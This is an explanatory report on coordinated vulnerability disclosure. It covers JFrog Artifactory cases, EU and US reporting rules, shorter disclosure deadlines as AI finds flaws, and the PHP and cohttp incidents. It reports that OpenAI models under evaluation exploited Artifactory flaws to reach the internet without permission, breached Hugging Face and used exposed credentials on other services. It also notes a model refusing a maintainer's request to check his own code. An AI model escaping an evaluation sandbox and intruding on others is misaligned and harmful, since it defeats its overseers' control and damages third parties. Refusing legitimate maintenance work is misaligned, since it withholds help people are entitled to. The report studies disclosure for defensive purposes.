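The fullest description of the process is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), from CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of flaws for decades. Two international standards are written for vendors. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how they deal with outsiders, mainly in receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they investigate and fix flaws internally. None of these documents is law.

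### The people involved

- The **finder** discovers the flaw and usually reports it. The CERT guide treats the reporter as a separate role, because a finder's employer may send the report.
- The **vendor** makes the product and has to fix it.
- The **coordinator** is a neutral go-between, such as CERT/CC or a national cybersecurity agency. It helps when a vendor doesn't answer, when the two sides disagree or when many vendors have the same flaw.
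- The **affected users** run the product and have to install the fix. Other people depend on them without ever touching the product, as the law firm's clients do.

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes guidance for flaws that affect several vendors at once. A flaw in a shared library may need fixes from dozens of companies, and a company that publishes the flaw early exposes the customers of all the others. FIRST therefore advises the companies to communicate closely, bring in a coordinator where that helps and be ready to act quickly if somebody leaks the flaw. JFrog can be one of those companies because Artifactory contains third-party code. On November 2, 2026, JFrog released updates for four CVEs in outside components. Three of the four belonged to one named problem that affected Go, Python and Java separately.

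### From private report to public details

Suppose an engineer at the law firm notices that a read-only token can delete a model from the firm's Artifactory server. Coordinated disclosure would then take ten steps, though some overlap in practice.

1. **Confirm the flaw.** The engineer repeats the deletion on a separate test server with the current version and an invented model. A wrong setting can look like a flaw, and testing on somebody else's server could do damage or break the law.
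2. **Preserve evidence.** The engineer saves the exact requests, the server's replies, the version number and the logs. If the logs show that a stranger has already used the flaw, the firm has a break-in to deal with too, and the vendor needs to know immediately.
3. **Find the vendor's contact.** Many vendors list one in a file called `security.txt` on their website. ISO/IEC 29147 expects vendors to offer a way to report flaws. GitHub's researcher used a form on JFrog's website in 2024.
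4. **Report privately.** The report explains how to reproduce the flaw, which versions have it and what an attacker could do with it. It should leave out clients' files and working passwords.
5. **Agree on a date.** CERT/CC has traditionally published 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, even without a fix, though deadlines of this kind are now changing. A fixed date gives the vendor a reason to finish.
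6. **Test the fix.** The vendor looks for the cause, checks whether the same mistake exists elsewhere and prepares a fix for each release series it supports. The finder then tries the original attack on the fixed version, along with some variations.
7. **Assign a CVE.** The organization that assigns the identifier reserves it in advance, and the public record stays empty until publication.
8. **Notify customers.** The vendor tells customers that an urgent update is coming or available. Early warnings help them find staff for the work, but each extra person who knows the details makes a leak more likely.
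9. **Publish.** The advisory lists the affected and fixed versions, the severity and any workaround. It should appear together with the fix and credit the finder.
10. **Release details later.** The finder explains how the flaw works once customers have had time to update. Defenders need this explanation to look for past attacks and to avoid similar mistakes.

Delaying publication of a flaw's details after the fix is released gives limited protection, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the fix changed. Installing the fix is therefore urgent even when nobody has published an explanation.

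### When a vendor numbers its own flaws

JFrog is a CVE Numbering Authority, so it assigns the identifiers for flaws in its own products. This is practical because the vendor knows best which versions have a flaw, and no other organization has to learn about it during the embargo.

But the vendor also decides whether a report describes a vulnerability, how many identifiers to assign, how to word the public record and when to publish it. Because the vendor sells the product, it has a reason to make choices that make the product look safer. A finder can take a dispute to the organization that oversees how the vendor assigns identifiers, but this takes time, and customers can't dispute the vendor's decisions about a flaw they don't know exists.

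Security tools typically find outdated software by comparing it with published CVE records. JFrog fixed CVE-2026-69106, the more serious of Oligo's two flaws, on July 16. According to Lutra Security's *Potential cache poisoning in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), JFrog reserved the identifier on August 3 and published it on August 12. So for 27 days, a customer could have been missing the fix for a flaw rated 8.8 without a warning from these tools. JFrog's notes for the July 16 release now list the CVE, but JFrog must have added it later, since the identifier didn't exist yet.

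In its October 26 release notes, JFrog mentioned several high-severity flaws but withheld their CVE identifiers to protect customers who hadn't upgraded, promising to publish the identifiers after a "disclosure review". Nearly four weeks later, they were still missing from JFrog's advisory table, so the lack of new entries there doesn't show that researchers had stopped finding flaws.

The wording of a record can also make a flaw sound milder than it is. In its entry for CVE-2026-66384, JFrog says only that a user may write data outside the intended Docker cache path. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes the same flaw as a way to replace a trusted container image. An administrator deciding what to patch first would probably react very differently to the two descriptions.

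Not all of JFrog's errors favor JFrog. In the inconsistent record for the other flaw Oligo found, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65922* (2026) reproduces, the score is higher than the text implies. A vendor trying to play down the flaw would be unlikely to have chosen the higher score. The better remedy is for finders to publish their own dated accounts, as GitHub and Oligo did.

### Four Artifactory cases

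The table counts days from the finder's report to JFrog. Oligo's two flaws have separate rows because JFrog handled them on different dates.

| Case | Report | Fix | JFrog's advisory | What the finder published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, CVE-2024-6915 | July 29, 2024 | August 5 (7 days) | August 5 (7 days) | Advisory without details, August 23 (25 days) |
| Oligo, CVE-2026-69106 | June 25, 2026 | July 16 (21 days) | August 12 (48 days) | Details, August 20 (56 days) |
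| Oligo, CVE-2026-65922 | June 25, 2026 | July 27 (32 days) | July 27 (32 days) | Details, August 20 (56 days) |
| OpenAI's zero-day | By July 21, 2026 | July 27 | July 27 | Product's name, July 28 |
| Login bypass, CVE-2026-82329 | Not public | August 28, 2026 | August 28 | No finder's account |

The handling of GitHub's report followed the standard disclosure process most closely. JFrog fixed the cache poisoning flaw in a week and published an advisory the same day, with fixed versions for eight release series. GitHub Security Lab waited another 18 days before issuing its own notice, which left out the technical details because the flaw was so serious, and explained the flaw in a later article.

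**Oligo's reports** took longer. The final wait, before Oligo's explanation was published, worked as intended. Infosecurity Magazine dates the explanation to August 20, after fixes and advisories for both flaws were public. Customers had the fix for CVE-2026-69106 for 35 days before the explanation appeared, but they had a public reason to install it quickly for only the last eight of those days.

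The Artifactory zero-day that OpenAI reported became public in an unusual order, with the incident announced six days before the product was named. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and then breached Hugging Face. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced the incident and said it had reported a zero-day to the vendor, but named neither the vendor nor the product. News reports that day, such as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), could identify the product only as third-party software. The vendor, JFrog, released fixes and named Artifactory on July 27, and OpenAI named it the next day.

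Withholding the name for a week was reasonable, because naming Artifactory would have told attackers where to look before any customer could install a fix. But it protected customers only partly, because OpenAI had described the product as a proxy and cache for package registries, and few products fit that description. An attacker could have started examining all of them, while Artifactory's customers didn't know they were the ones at risk.

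OpenAI had also reported an earlier Artifactory flaw on July 6. Its description matches CVE-2026-65616, the refresh-token flaw. JFrog fixed that flaw nine days later, on July 15, and published the advisory on July 27, 21 days after the report.

**The login bypass** shows how little time customers may have to install a fix after a flaw is published. JFrog published CVE-2026-82329 on August 28, with fixes for all six release series it then supported. *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026) reported attacks on September 1, four days later. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security records that CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on September 2. JFrog hasn't said when it learned of the flaw, so outsiders can't tell how long the fix took.

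CISA had already added CVE-2026-66384 to its KEV catalog on August 27, despite the flaw's score of only 5.3. OpenAI's technical report confirms that the company's models had begun using the flaw on July 9, which was 34 days before the public fix and 49 days before the KEV entry. Bissett counts the login bypass as only the second Artifactory flaw in the catalog, so on September 3 the catalog still didn't include CVE-2026-65616, which OpenAI's models had apparently used in June. A flaw's absence from the KEV catalog is therefore weak evidence that nobody has exploited it.

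### Was JFrog's response fast?

JFrog's July 27 post describes its handling of OpenAI's findings as the standard the industry needs. It says that a vendor that delays acting on a model-found zero-day for weeks helps attackers. On August 5, JFrog added that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the "first security event".

JFrog fixed the urgent flaws quickly, taking seven days for the one GitHub reported and nine for the first one OpenAI reported. It fixed the zero-day six days after OpenAI announced it on July 21, though the report may have reached JFrog a day or so before the announcement. These times are good for a program that customers install in many versions, since a rushed fix can break their builds or leave part of the flaw open. Every fix with a known report date came within CERT/CC's traditional 45 days.

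One of Oligo's two flaws took three weeks and the other more than four. Nobody is known to have exploited them, and a vendor with dozens of reports has to start with the most urgent. But the flaws were also unknown to the public and had no fix, and one scored 8.8, so three weeks is slow by the standard in JFrog's own post.

The two-day claim is hard to reconcile with the published dates. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery of the breach on July 19. On July 21 OpenAI wrote that it was still working with the vendor on a patch, and the public fix came on July 27. The claim is also hard to fit to the earlier break-in, which OpenAI began investigating on July 5. OpenAI had a rebuilt server within hours, but it had blocked the vulnerable routes itself, and JFrog's fix for that flaw came on July 15. JFrog may have given OpenAI a private patch and counted from some other event,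 but neither company has said so.

JFrog's claim of "fully patched" can't have covered every flaw unless OpenAI also had a private fix for CVE-2026-66384, because JFrog didn't release the public fix until August 12, a week after making the claim. It isn't clear when OpenAI reported this flaw. OpenAI was still reviewing its models' activity in late July, so it may have reported the flaw only shortly before JFrog fixed it.

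The date of the first fixed version also doesn't show how much harder the upgrade was for some customers than for others. For CVE-2026-65922, JFrog's table lists fixes in six release series, but for CVE-2026-69106 it lists every version before 7.146.28 as affected and gives no fixed version in the older series, four of which JFrog still supported. A customer on one of those four had to move to a newer series, with more to test and more changes that could break something, so installing the fix that JFrog counted as finished on July 16 might have taken weeks.

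For the two flaws that attackers later combined to gain administrator access, the problem was instead the order in which JFrog fixed its versions. JFrog's table shows that it fixed the first flaw, CVE-2026-42018, in version 7.146.8, which came out before May 26. In four older series, the fix came in versions numbered just above those with the July 27 fixes, so it probably came after that date. JFrog published the advisory on August 12. For at least two months, then, anyone who compared versions of the newest series could have discovered a flaw that customers on the older series couldn't yet fix. There is no sign that attackers learned of it this way.

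The second flaw, CVE-2026-42016, never affected the 7.146 series. Going by Bissett's support dates, that series began in April, so a fix existed at least three months before the advisory of July 27. Wiz's scan found many installations still without the fix. Smith counts their delay from July 27, but it is longer if counted from when the fix became available. Owners had less reason to update before July 27, because JFrog hadn't yet told them that the newer version fixed a security flaw.

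JFrog generally fixes flaws quickly when it knows they are urgent. It has done less well at telling customers about fixes and adding those fixes to older versions, and customers depend on both.

### What OpenAI owed Hugging Face and others

The CERT guide mostly describes a finder who studies a product and reports its flaws to the vendor. OpenAI was also a user of Artifactory, and its own models had used the flaws to harm other companies. It therefore had duties to JFrog, to the companies its models had broken into and to everyone else running Artifactory.

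OpenAI's first duty was to stop the harm. Its technical report says that an internal team noticed models reaching the internet without permission around May 26. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog on July 6, about six weeks after the team noticed the unauthorized access, though the team may not have known in May that a flaw in Artifactory was involved. Evaluations resumed on July 7 with some added protections. The models were back on the internet on July 8, and the breach of Hugging Face followed on July 11.

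OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A company that runs a flawed tool can learn of an attack before the vendor or the victims do, because the evidence is in its logs. If the company treats the attack as only an internal problem and doesn't share that evidence, nobody else can act on it.

The second duty was to tell the victims. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent had reached internal datasets and credentials, and that the company didn't know which model was behind the attack. Hugging Face had already informed law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence of its models'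 involvement on July 20 and told Hugging Face the same day.

Once OpenAI knew, it acted quickly. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials and found some in common, which helped establish that they were investigating the same incident. The exchange also shows that a finder can warn a victim without breaking an embargo on a flaw, so the embargo doesn't justify delaying the warning. Hugging Face needed to know which accounts, addresses and credentials the attacker had used, but it could revoke a stolen key without an explanation of the flaw in Artifactory.

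The duty extends to smaller victims. OpenAI reported in its July 28 update that the models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services in the same incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It said it was notifying the owners of those services directly. The models only read two of the four accounts, but their owners still had to replace the credentials because anyone else who had found them could use them.

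OpenAI also had to preserve evidence that might embarrass it. When it took the first compromised server offline on July 5, it kept the server's storage. Later it brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to assess the models' behavior. Outside checks matter more in this case than in an ordinary disclosure because OpenAI was investigating its own responsibility and deciding which facts to publish.

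The same reasoning would apply to the law firm on a smaller scale. Suppose an intruder used an unknown Artifactory flaw to read the case files of three clients. The firm should tell JFrog about the flaw and keep its details private until there is a fix. It should tell the three clients what the intruder took as soon as it knows, even if the fix is still weeks away.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this reporting compulsory for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027, but its reporting duties started on September 11, 2026, and they cover products already on the market. Bissett's article of September 3 likewise expected them to take effect that month. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, Article 14 of the Act as adopted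 sets three deadlines:

- **24 hours** for an early warning.
- **72 hours** for a notification that describes the product, the flaw and the exploit in general terms, along with any measures taken or available.
- **14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available** for a final report, including the flaw's severity and effects and what the manufacturer knows about the attacker.

The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation. A severe incident that affects the product's security has the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

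The login bypass came shortly before these rules began to apply on September 11. If they had applied and JFrog had learned of the attacks on September 1, its early warning would have been due on September 2 and its notification on September 4. The final report would have been due on September 11, because the fix had been available since August 28. CISA added CVE-2026-42016 and CVE-2026-42018 to its catalog on the day the rules began to apply. Those two may have been among the first flaws the EU rules covered, depending on when JFrog learned of attacks using them. The reports aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether JFrog filed any.

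The Act wouldn't have made JFrog fix the flaws Oligo found any sooner, because its reporting deadlines start with exploitation, not with a researcher's report. It also doesn't require outside finders such as Oligo to report flaws. It's unclear how the rules would treat an incident like OpenAI's. They define exploitation as the act of a malicious actor without the system owner's permission, but in this case the system's owner was running the models that attacked it.

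Dozens of security specialists objected to the reporting rule in an open letter in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. They worried that governments would collect details of unfixed flaws, which spies or thieves could then obtain. The final text requires less technical detail in early reports and lets the response team that first receives a report delay sharing it with other countries for good security reasons. These changes reduce the danger, but any system that collects reports about unfixed flaws will attract attackers.

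From December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to have a disclosure policy and to publish information about the flaws they have fixed. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the fix. JFrog's decision in October to withhold its CVEs might qualify at first, but the delay will become harder to justify the longer a fix has been available.

In the US, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, the June 2026 order on patching priorities, applies to federal civilian agencies as users of software and places no duty on JFrog. Agencies had three days to fix the login bypass, but Intruder lists 14 days for CVE-2026-66384, and its page *CVE-2026-42016* (2026) lists the same period for that flaw.

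These periods start when CISA lists a flaw, which can be long after the fix. An agency that waited for the listing and then took the full period would have fixed CVE-2026-42016 on September 25, 60 days after JFrog's advisory. For the login bypass, the same agency would have finished in eight days. The 14-day period also seems long for a flaw that attackers were combining with another to become administrators. CISA may have allowed it because attackers need an account to exploit CVE-2026-42016 on its own.

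In the KEV entries, CISA tells agencies to update, refers them to its requirements for forensic triage (a first check for signs that attackers have already broken in), and tells them to stop using a product if no fix or workaround is available. The last instruction could affect agencies that still run Artifactory 7.104. Support for that series ended on July 30, which was 29 days before JFrog published the login bypass. JFrog plans no fix for it, so an agency that can't upgrade quickly may have to turn the server off.

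## Disclosure deadlines and secrecy when AI finds the flaws

A finder who keeps a flaw secret while the vendor fixes it assumes that nobody else will find it first. That used to be a fairly safe assumption, because finding a serious flaw in a well-tested program took an expert weeks. AI models have made it riskier, and in 2026 several companies and software projects changed how long they keep flaws secret.

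### From 90 days to 30

Many finders give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The best-known is Project Zero, a Google team that has searched widely used software for flaws since 2014. A deadline pressures vendors that would otherwise leave flaws unfixed for years, and 90 days is long enough for most vendors to write, test and release a fix. Giving every vendor the same deadline also saves the finder from arguing about each case.

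Under the rules Project Zero had in July 2025, a vendor that releases a fix within 90 days gets another 30 before the team publishes technical details, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway, though a vendor that is nearly ready can get 14 extra days. The deadline is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. That month the team also began a trial of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls.

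Anthropic, whose models find many flaws in other people's software, also used 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, sets shorter periods for reports the company sends on or after January 1, 2027:

| Period | Until then | From January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to publication, high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
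| Report to publication, any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| No reply from the maintainer, until Anthropic turns to a coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Release of a fix to full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Report to publication, flaw under active attack | 7 days | 7 days |

According to Anthropic, the 90-day custom assumed that people write fixes at human speed and that a second finder was unlikely. Neither assumption still holds, it argues, because models can now help write fixes and different finders are reporting the same flaw more often. Anthropic gives no figures for these duplicate reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence favors 30 days over 20 or 60.

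Anthropic makes exceptions to these deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. In those cases, it will agree on a timetable with the vendor. The deadlines also don't cover flaws that a model has reported and no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that Anthropic didn't say which deadline those findings follow.

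Anthropic also holds reports of serious flaws that it sent more than 90 days ago and that are still secret. It is giving the maintainers of the affected projects 30 more days before it publishes. Zorz points out that they have already missed a deadline three times as long as the new one. A shorter deadline alone therefore probably wouldn't have made them faster. Anthropic says it will keep sending patches with its reports where possible, and will agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings.

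Some maintainers fix flaws long before any of these deadlines. Calif, a security research company, reported a flaw to the Apache web server project on May 27, 2026, and a developer fixed it the same day.

### The chance of a second finder

Suppose other people find a particular flaw at an average rate of *r* times a year, and no day is likelier than any other. The chance that at least one of them finds it within *T* years is

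*P* = 1 − e^(−*rT*)

This follows from splitting the period into *n* short steps. The chance of a discovery in one step is about *rT*/*n*, so the chance of no discovery in any step is about (1 − *rT*/*n*)^*n*. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rT*). The rates below are illustrative, not measured.

| Rate | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years (*r* = 0.1) | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
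| Once a year (*r* = 1) | 8% | 12% | 22% |
| Six times a year (*r* = 6) | 39% | 52% | 77% |

At the lowest rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 avoids a second finder in fewer than 2% of cases, which hardly justifies rushing a fix. At the highest rate, it avoids a second finder in 38% of cases. Even then, someone else finds the flaw within 30 days 39% of the time, so a vendor that expects such rates should try to finish the fix well before the deadline.

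The formula leaves out three things. A second finder who reports the flaw does no harm, so the rate that matters for safety is lower than *r*. The rate also isn't constant, because dozens of people may try a new model on the same program in the week of the model's release. An attacker may also have known about the flaw for years before anyone reported it.

The largest omission is the time users take to install the fix. A company that runs its own Artifactory server stays exposed until its staff update it, while attackers study the fix. Adding this second period gives

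*P* = 1 − e^(−(*r*₁*T*₁ + *r*₂*T*₂))

Here *T*₁ is the secret period and *T*₂ is the time from the fix's release until a given server has it. *P* is now the chance that somebody else can exploit the flaw before that server has the fix.

Suppose, again for illustration, that *r*₁ is 6 and *r*₂ is 100. Releasing the fix 60 days sooner lowers the sum in the exponent by 6 × 60/365, or about 0.99, and installing it 3.6 days sooner lowers the sum by the same amount. When Wiz scanned Artifactory servers two weeks after the fix for the login bypass, 49% were still open to attack. For those servers, the 14 days add 3.8 to the sum, while 90 days of secrecy would add 1.5. If attackers can read fixes this well, slow installation matters more than the choice of deadline.

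### PHP in October 2026

In August 2026, Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. Calif was working in OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, which gives open-source projects access to models that OpenAI otherwise restricts.

According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), Calif reported the flaw on August 11. Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second, related one, and sent its report on August 24. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on September 18, with more ways to exploit it.

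PHP stops a request that uses too much memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a request hit this limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave internal data half finished and later treat it as valid, which corrupted its memory. An attacker could use this to run code on the server without an account. Every PHP installation that served web requests was affected (Barnes (2026), in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, lists the common ones), and only an update gave complete protection. In one common setup, the PHP team's test attack worked before any of the website's code had run.

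The response took about two months. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others prepared protections for their customers. Progress on one flaw was slow. The Foundation said this was because PHP makes decisions by consensus and has too few specialists, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

The secrecy failed in the last two days:

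- On October 20 the flaws' CVE identifiers leaked. PHP moved its release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21, and announced it publicly. Distributors, who turn PHP into installable packages for different systems, were still preparing theirs.
- Half an hour later, Calif posted a video of a working attack by mistake.
- At 07:41 UTC on October 21, Chainguard, a company that sells secured container images, published images containing the fix. It had received the fix in confidence as a distributor.
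- PHP released its updates at 13:40 UTC, a time that EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) takes from a statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Many websites had gone offline to wait for the update, according to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he released the fix early because attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation called the release a unilateral break of the embargo and said it had found no working public exploit. Both accounts could be true, because attackers can use an exploit without publishing it. But the early release mainly protected Chainguard's customers. For the next six hours, anyone could study the fix by comparing Chainguard's new images with the old ones, while most PHP users had no official update to install. Lorenc stood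 by his decision but apologized for the extra stress on the maintainers.

It isn't clear how widely attackers used the flaws. On October 21, the PHP Foundation said it had found no working public exploit. By November 19, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) was calling the flaws "widely exploited". Attacks may have spread in between, or Slashdot's description may be imprecise.

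Two days after the October release, somebody published another PHP flaw that let attackers run code, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. PHP fixed it on November 19, so a critical flaw was public for nearly four weeks without an official fix. The November release fixed seven critical flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of them existed because an October fix was incomplete.

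PHP received two more reports of the original flaw in the 71 days between Calif's report and the release, or about ten a year. One case can't establish a rate, especially a case that became famous partly because several teams found the same flaw. OpenAI was also running the program in which Calif made its discovery. Still, *r* = 6 no longer looks extreme for software that many people are examining with similar models. More people may also have found the flaw, since an attacker wouldn't have reported it.

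Lorenc said that one of the researchers mentioned a PHP flaw was coming, and Chainguard's team found the same flaws that night with a leading AI model. This is one company's account, but it suggests that a finder may need very little information, which is a problem for any policy that names a product before its fix is ready, including Project Zero's trial. Leaks are an old problem. In 2008, Moussouris helped coordinate the response to a major flaw in the internet's naming system, and a security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the fixes came out.

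### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described the two-month response and drew a general plan from it. The plan is meant for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, lists its five stages:

1. **Confirm and fix.** Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, judge its effects, and write and test a fix. They use leading AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
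2. **Prepare the protectors.** A few organizations get early notice. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, and a security company might write a filter that blocks the attack.
3. **Involve governments.** For PHP, these included the White House, CISA and international partners.
4. **Widen the circle.** Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
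5. **Publish and support.** After the release, the responders publish guidance and keep helping while operators install the fix.

The maintainers decide who gets early notice based on whether an organization protects others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant gets only what its job requires, which could be a list of signs of an attack or a complete working exploit. The group reconsiders its timetable if attackers use the flaw, news of it leaks, a public code change reveals it, or slow repairs are putting users at risk.

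The second and fourth stages make the update easier for everyone who gets the notice, but they also add places where the secret can leak. If each of *n* organizations independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 10% for ten organizations and 39% for fifty. The 1% is hypothetical, but the PHP secret did leak, and one of the organizations with early access released the fix before the agreed time. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and is asking outsiders how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks, and how long the secret period should last.

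A long first stage can help because a rushed fix may leave part of the flaw open. But extra time doesn't guarantee a complete fix. PHP's maintainers had two months, and one of their fixes was still incomplete.

OpenAI is also asking whether governments or operators should be allowed to exploit a flaw to repair systems they own but can no longer log in to. Its long-term idea is to scan the whole internet constantly, with automatic warnings or repairs. Such a scan would not help an internal repository with no public address.

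### cohttp and the ten-minute probes

cohttp is a library for handling web requests in the programming language OCaml. Its maintainer, Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes a path traversal flaw that somebody had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable and reported to him privately in August.

Before studying the details, he told his own AI agent only to look for problems in how the library handles paths. Claude Fable refused because of its security restrictions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, found several related problems, and his agent wrote a working attack against a local server in under a minute.

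Madhavapeddy then posted his proposed fix publicly on GitHub so other developers could check it. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that matched the flaw he was fixing. They contained percent-encoded traversal sequences, which write the instruction to go up a folder as `%2e%2e%2f` instead of `../`. He concluded that automated programs watch public code repositories for security fixes.

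He may well be right, but the timing of requests to one website is weak evidence. Scanners constantly send traversal requests to ordinary websites, and some would have arrived that day anyway. Comparing that day's requests with the same server's logs from the weeks before would help. His one-minute attack is more convincing, since it shows what anyone with a vague hint and an open model could have done.

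Attackers could read the fix for about a week before users could install it in a release. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the proposed fix to August 14 and the release to August 28, but Madhavapeddy announced the release in a post dated August 22, which makes the gap eight days. The project could have avoided this gap by reviewing the fix in private, but fewer people would have reviewed it.

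Madhavapeddy also reports that the average time from a flaw's fix to its first exploitation fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days, meaning that attackers now start a week before the fix. This average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers used secretly for months can pull it below zero, so it doesn't mean that attackers have a typical flaw a week early. It does suggest that for the flaws attackers care about most, secrecy often fails before the vendor is ready.

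### More reports than maintainers can check

A shorter deadline helps only if somebody has time to write the fix. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that the main developers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into many other programs, are close to their limit. In one week in October, the project received about ten new reports a day and had thirteen confirmed flaws waiting, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If assessing each report takes half an hour, that is five hours of work every day before anyone starts on a fix. curl gets this many reports without paying rewards for them, so other projects can't expect to stop the reports just by ending their payments.

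Many of these reports describe real but unimportant flaws. Stenberg writes that AI models try strange combinations of options that no real program would use, and people then report every oddity as a vulnerability. The project can't ignore these reports, because if it refuses a finder a CVE, the finder can appeal and get one from somebody else.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and only high and critical ones in private. More than 90% of recent submissions were rated below high. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will share the work and check fixes before a release, since researchers with AI tools already search each published fix for mistakes. He admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) encourages other open-source projects to adopt a similar policy.

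Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, taught new members that they owed finders a quick reply in return for reporting a rare discovery confidentially. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, he now thinks that maintainers and attackers can both use a model to find the same flaws. He sees the hard part as deciding which ones are real, and thinks an unknown outsider can't help much with that.

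PHP's security team is also small, with a few volunteers and paid contractors who read every report and try to reproduce it before giving a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Larger institutions have similar trouble. CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order* mentions complaints about report volume from MITRE, which runs the CVE program, and Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development.

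Some AI companies now help fix bugs as well as report them. Patch the Planet found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in its first week, according to *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) by the security company Trail of Bits. The company's engineers turned some of these into 64 proposed code changes, which save maintainers more time than reports alone would. Maintainers still have to review each change, so even good fixes can overwhelm a project with two active maintainers.

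### Invented flaws

Other reports describe flaws that don't exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake flaws included six supposedly critical ones in SQLite, a widely used database program. The false entries reached the National Vulnerability Database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10.

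JFrog chose a suspicious source, so its result can't be used to estimate how many CVEs are false overall. But it does show that a CVE number and a high score don't prove that anyone has reproduced a flaw. If the law firm's scanner reported one of these entries, staff might spend an evening on an emergency update that fixed nothing. Constantin expects AI coding agents to be fooled most easily, since they may try to repair code that was never broken.

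If the 30 days start when a report arrives, anybody with a model can force a vendor to investigate hundreds of invented flaws at once, while the real ones wait in the same queue. It would be fairer to start the 30 days only when a person has reproduced the flaw. Anthropic's policy comes close to this by exempting findings that no person has reviewed.

### Red Hat's case for a human-led process

Red Hat, which sells and supports a version of Linux, thinks the speed of AI is a poor reason to abandon coordination. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that people and trust must still drive the process. A Spanish article with the same title, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026), explains why. After a flaw is found, experts still have to confirm it, judge its real effects, write a reliable fix and tell operators how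 to protect themselves, and they need to trust one another to do this together.

Red Hat's support records back up the part about operators. After a flaw called Copy Fail became public, customers had opened 1,132 support cases by noon on May 12, and the total passed 1,300 later that month. Red Hat reports that some of these customers depended on old applications that tend to break when the operating system changes. A model that writes a fix in an hour doesn't help them much, because their delay comes from testing.

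Red Hat earns money from the support it recommends, and the PHP case partly weakens its argument. People who knew and trusted one another ran that response, but people also posted the video by accident and released the images early. Still, people rather than models decided whom to warn and how to adapt the fix to older versions. Red Hat's argument is strongest for that kind of work, and weaker as a reason to keep a flaw secret for longer.

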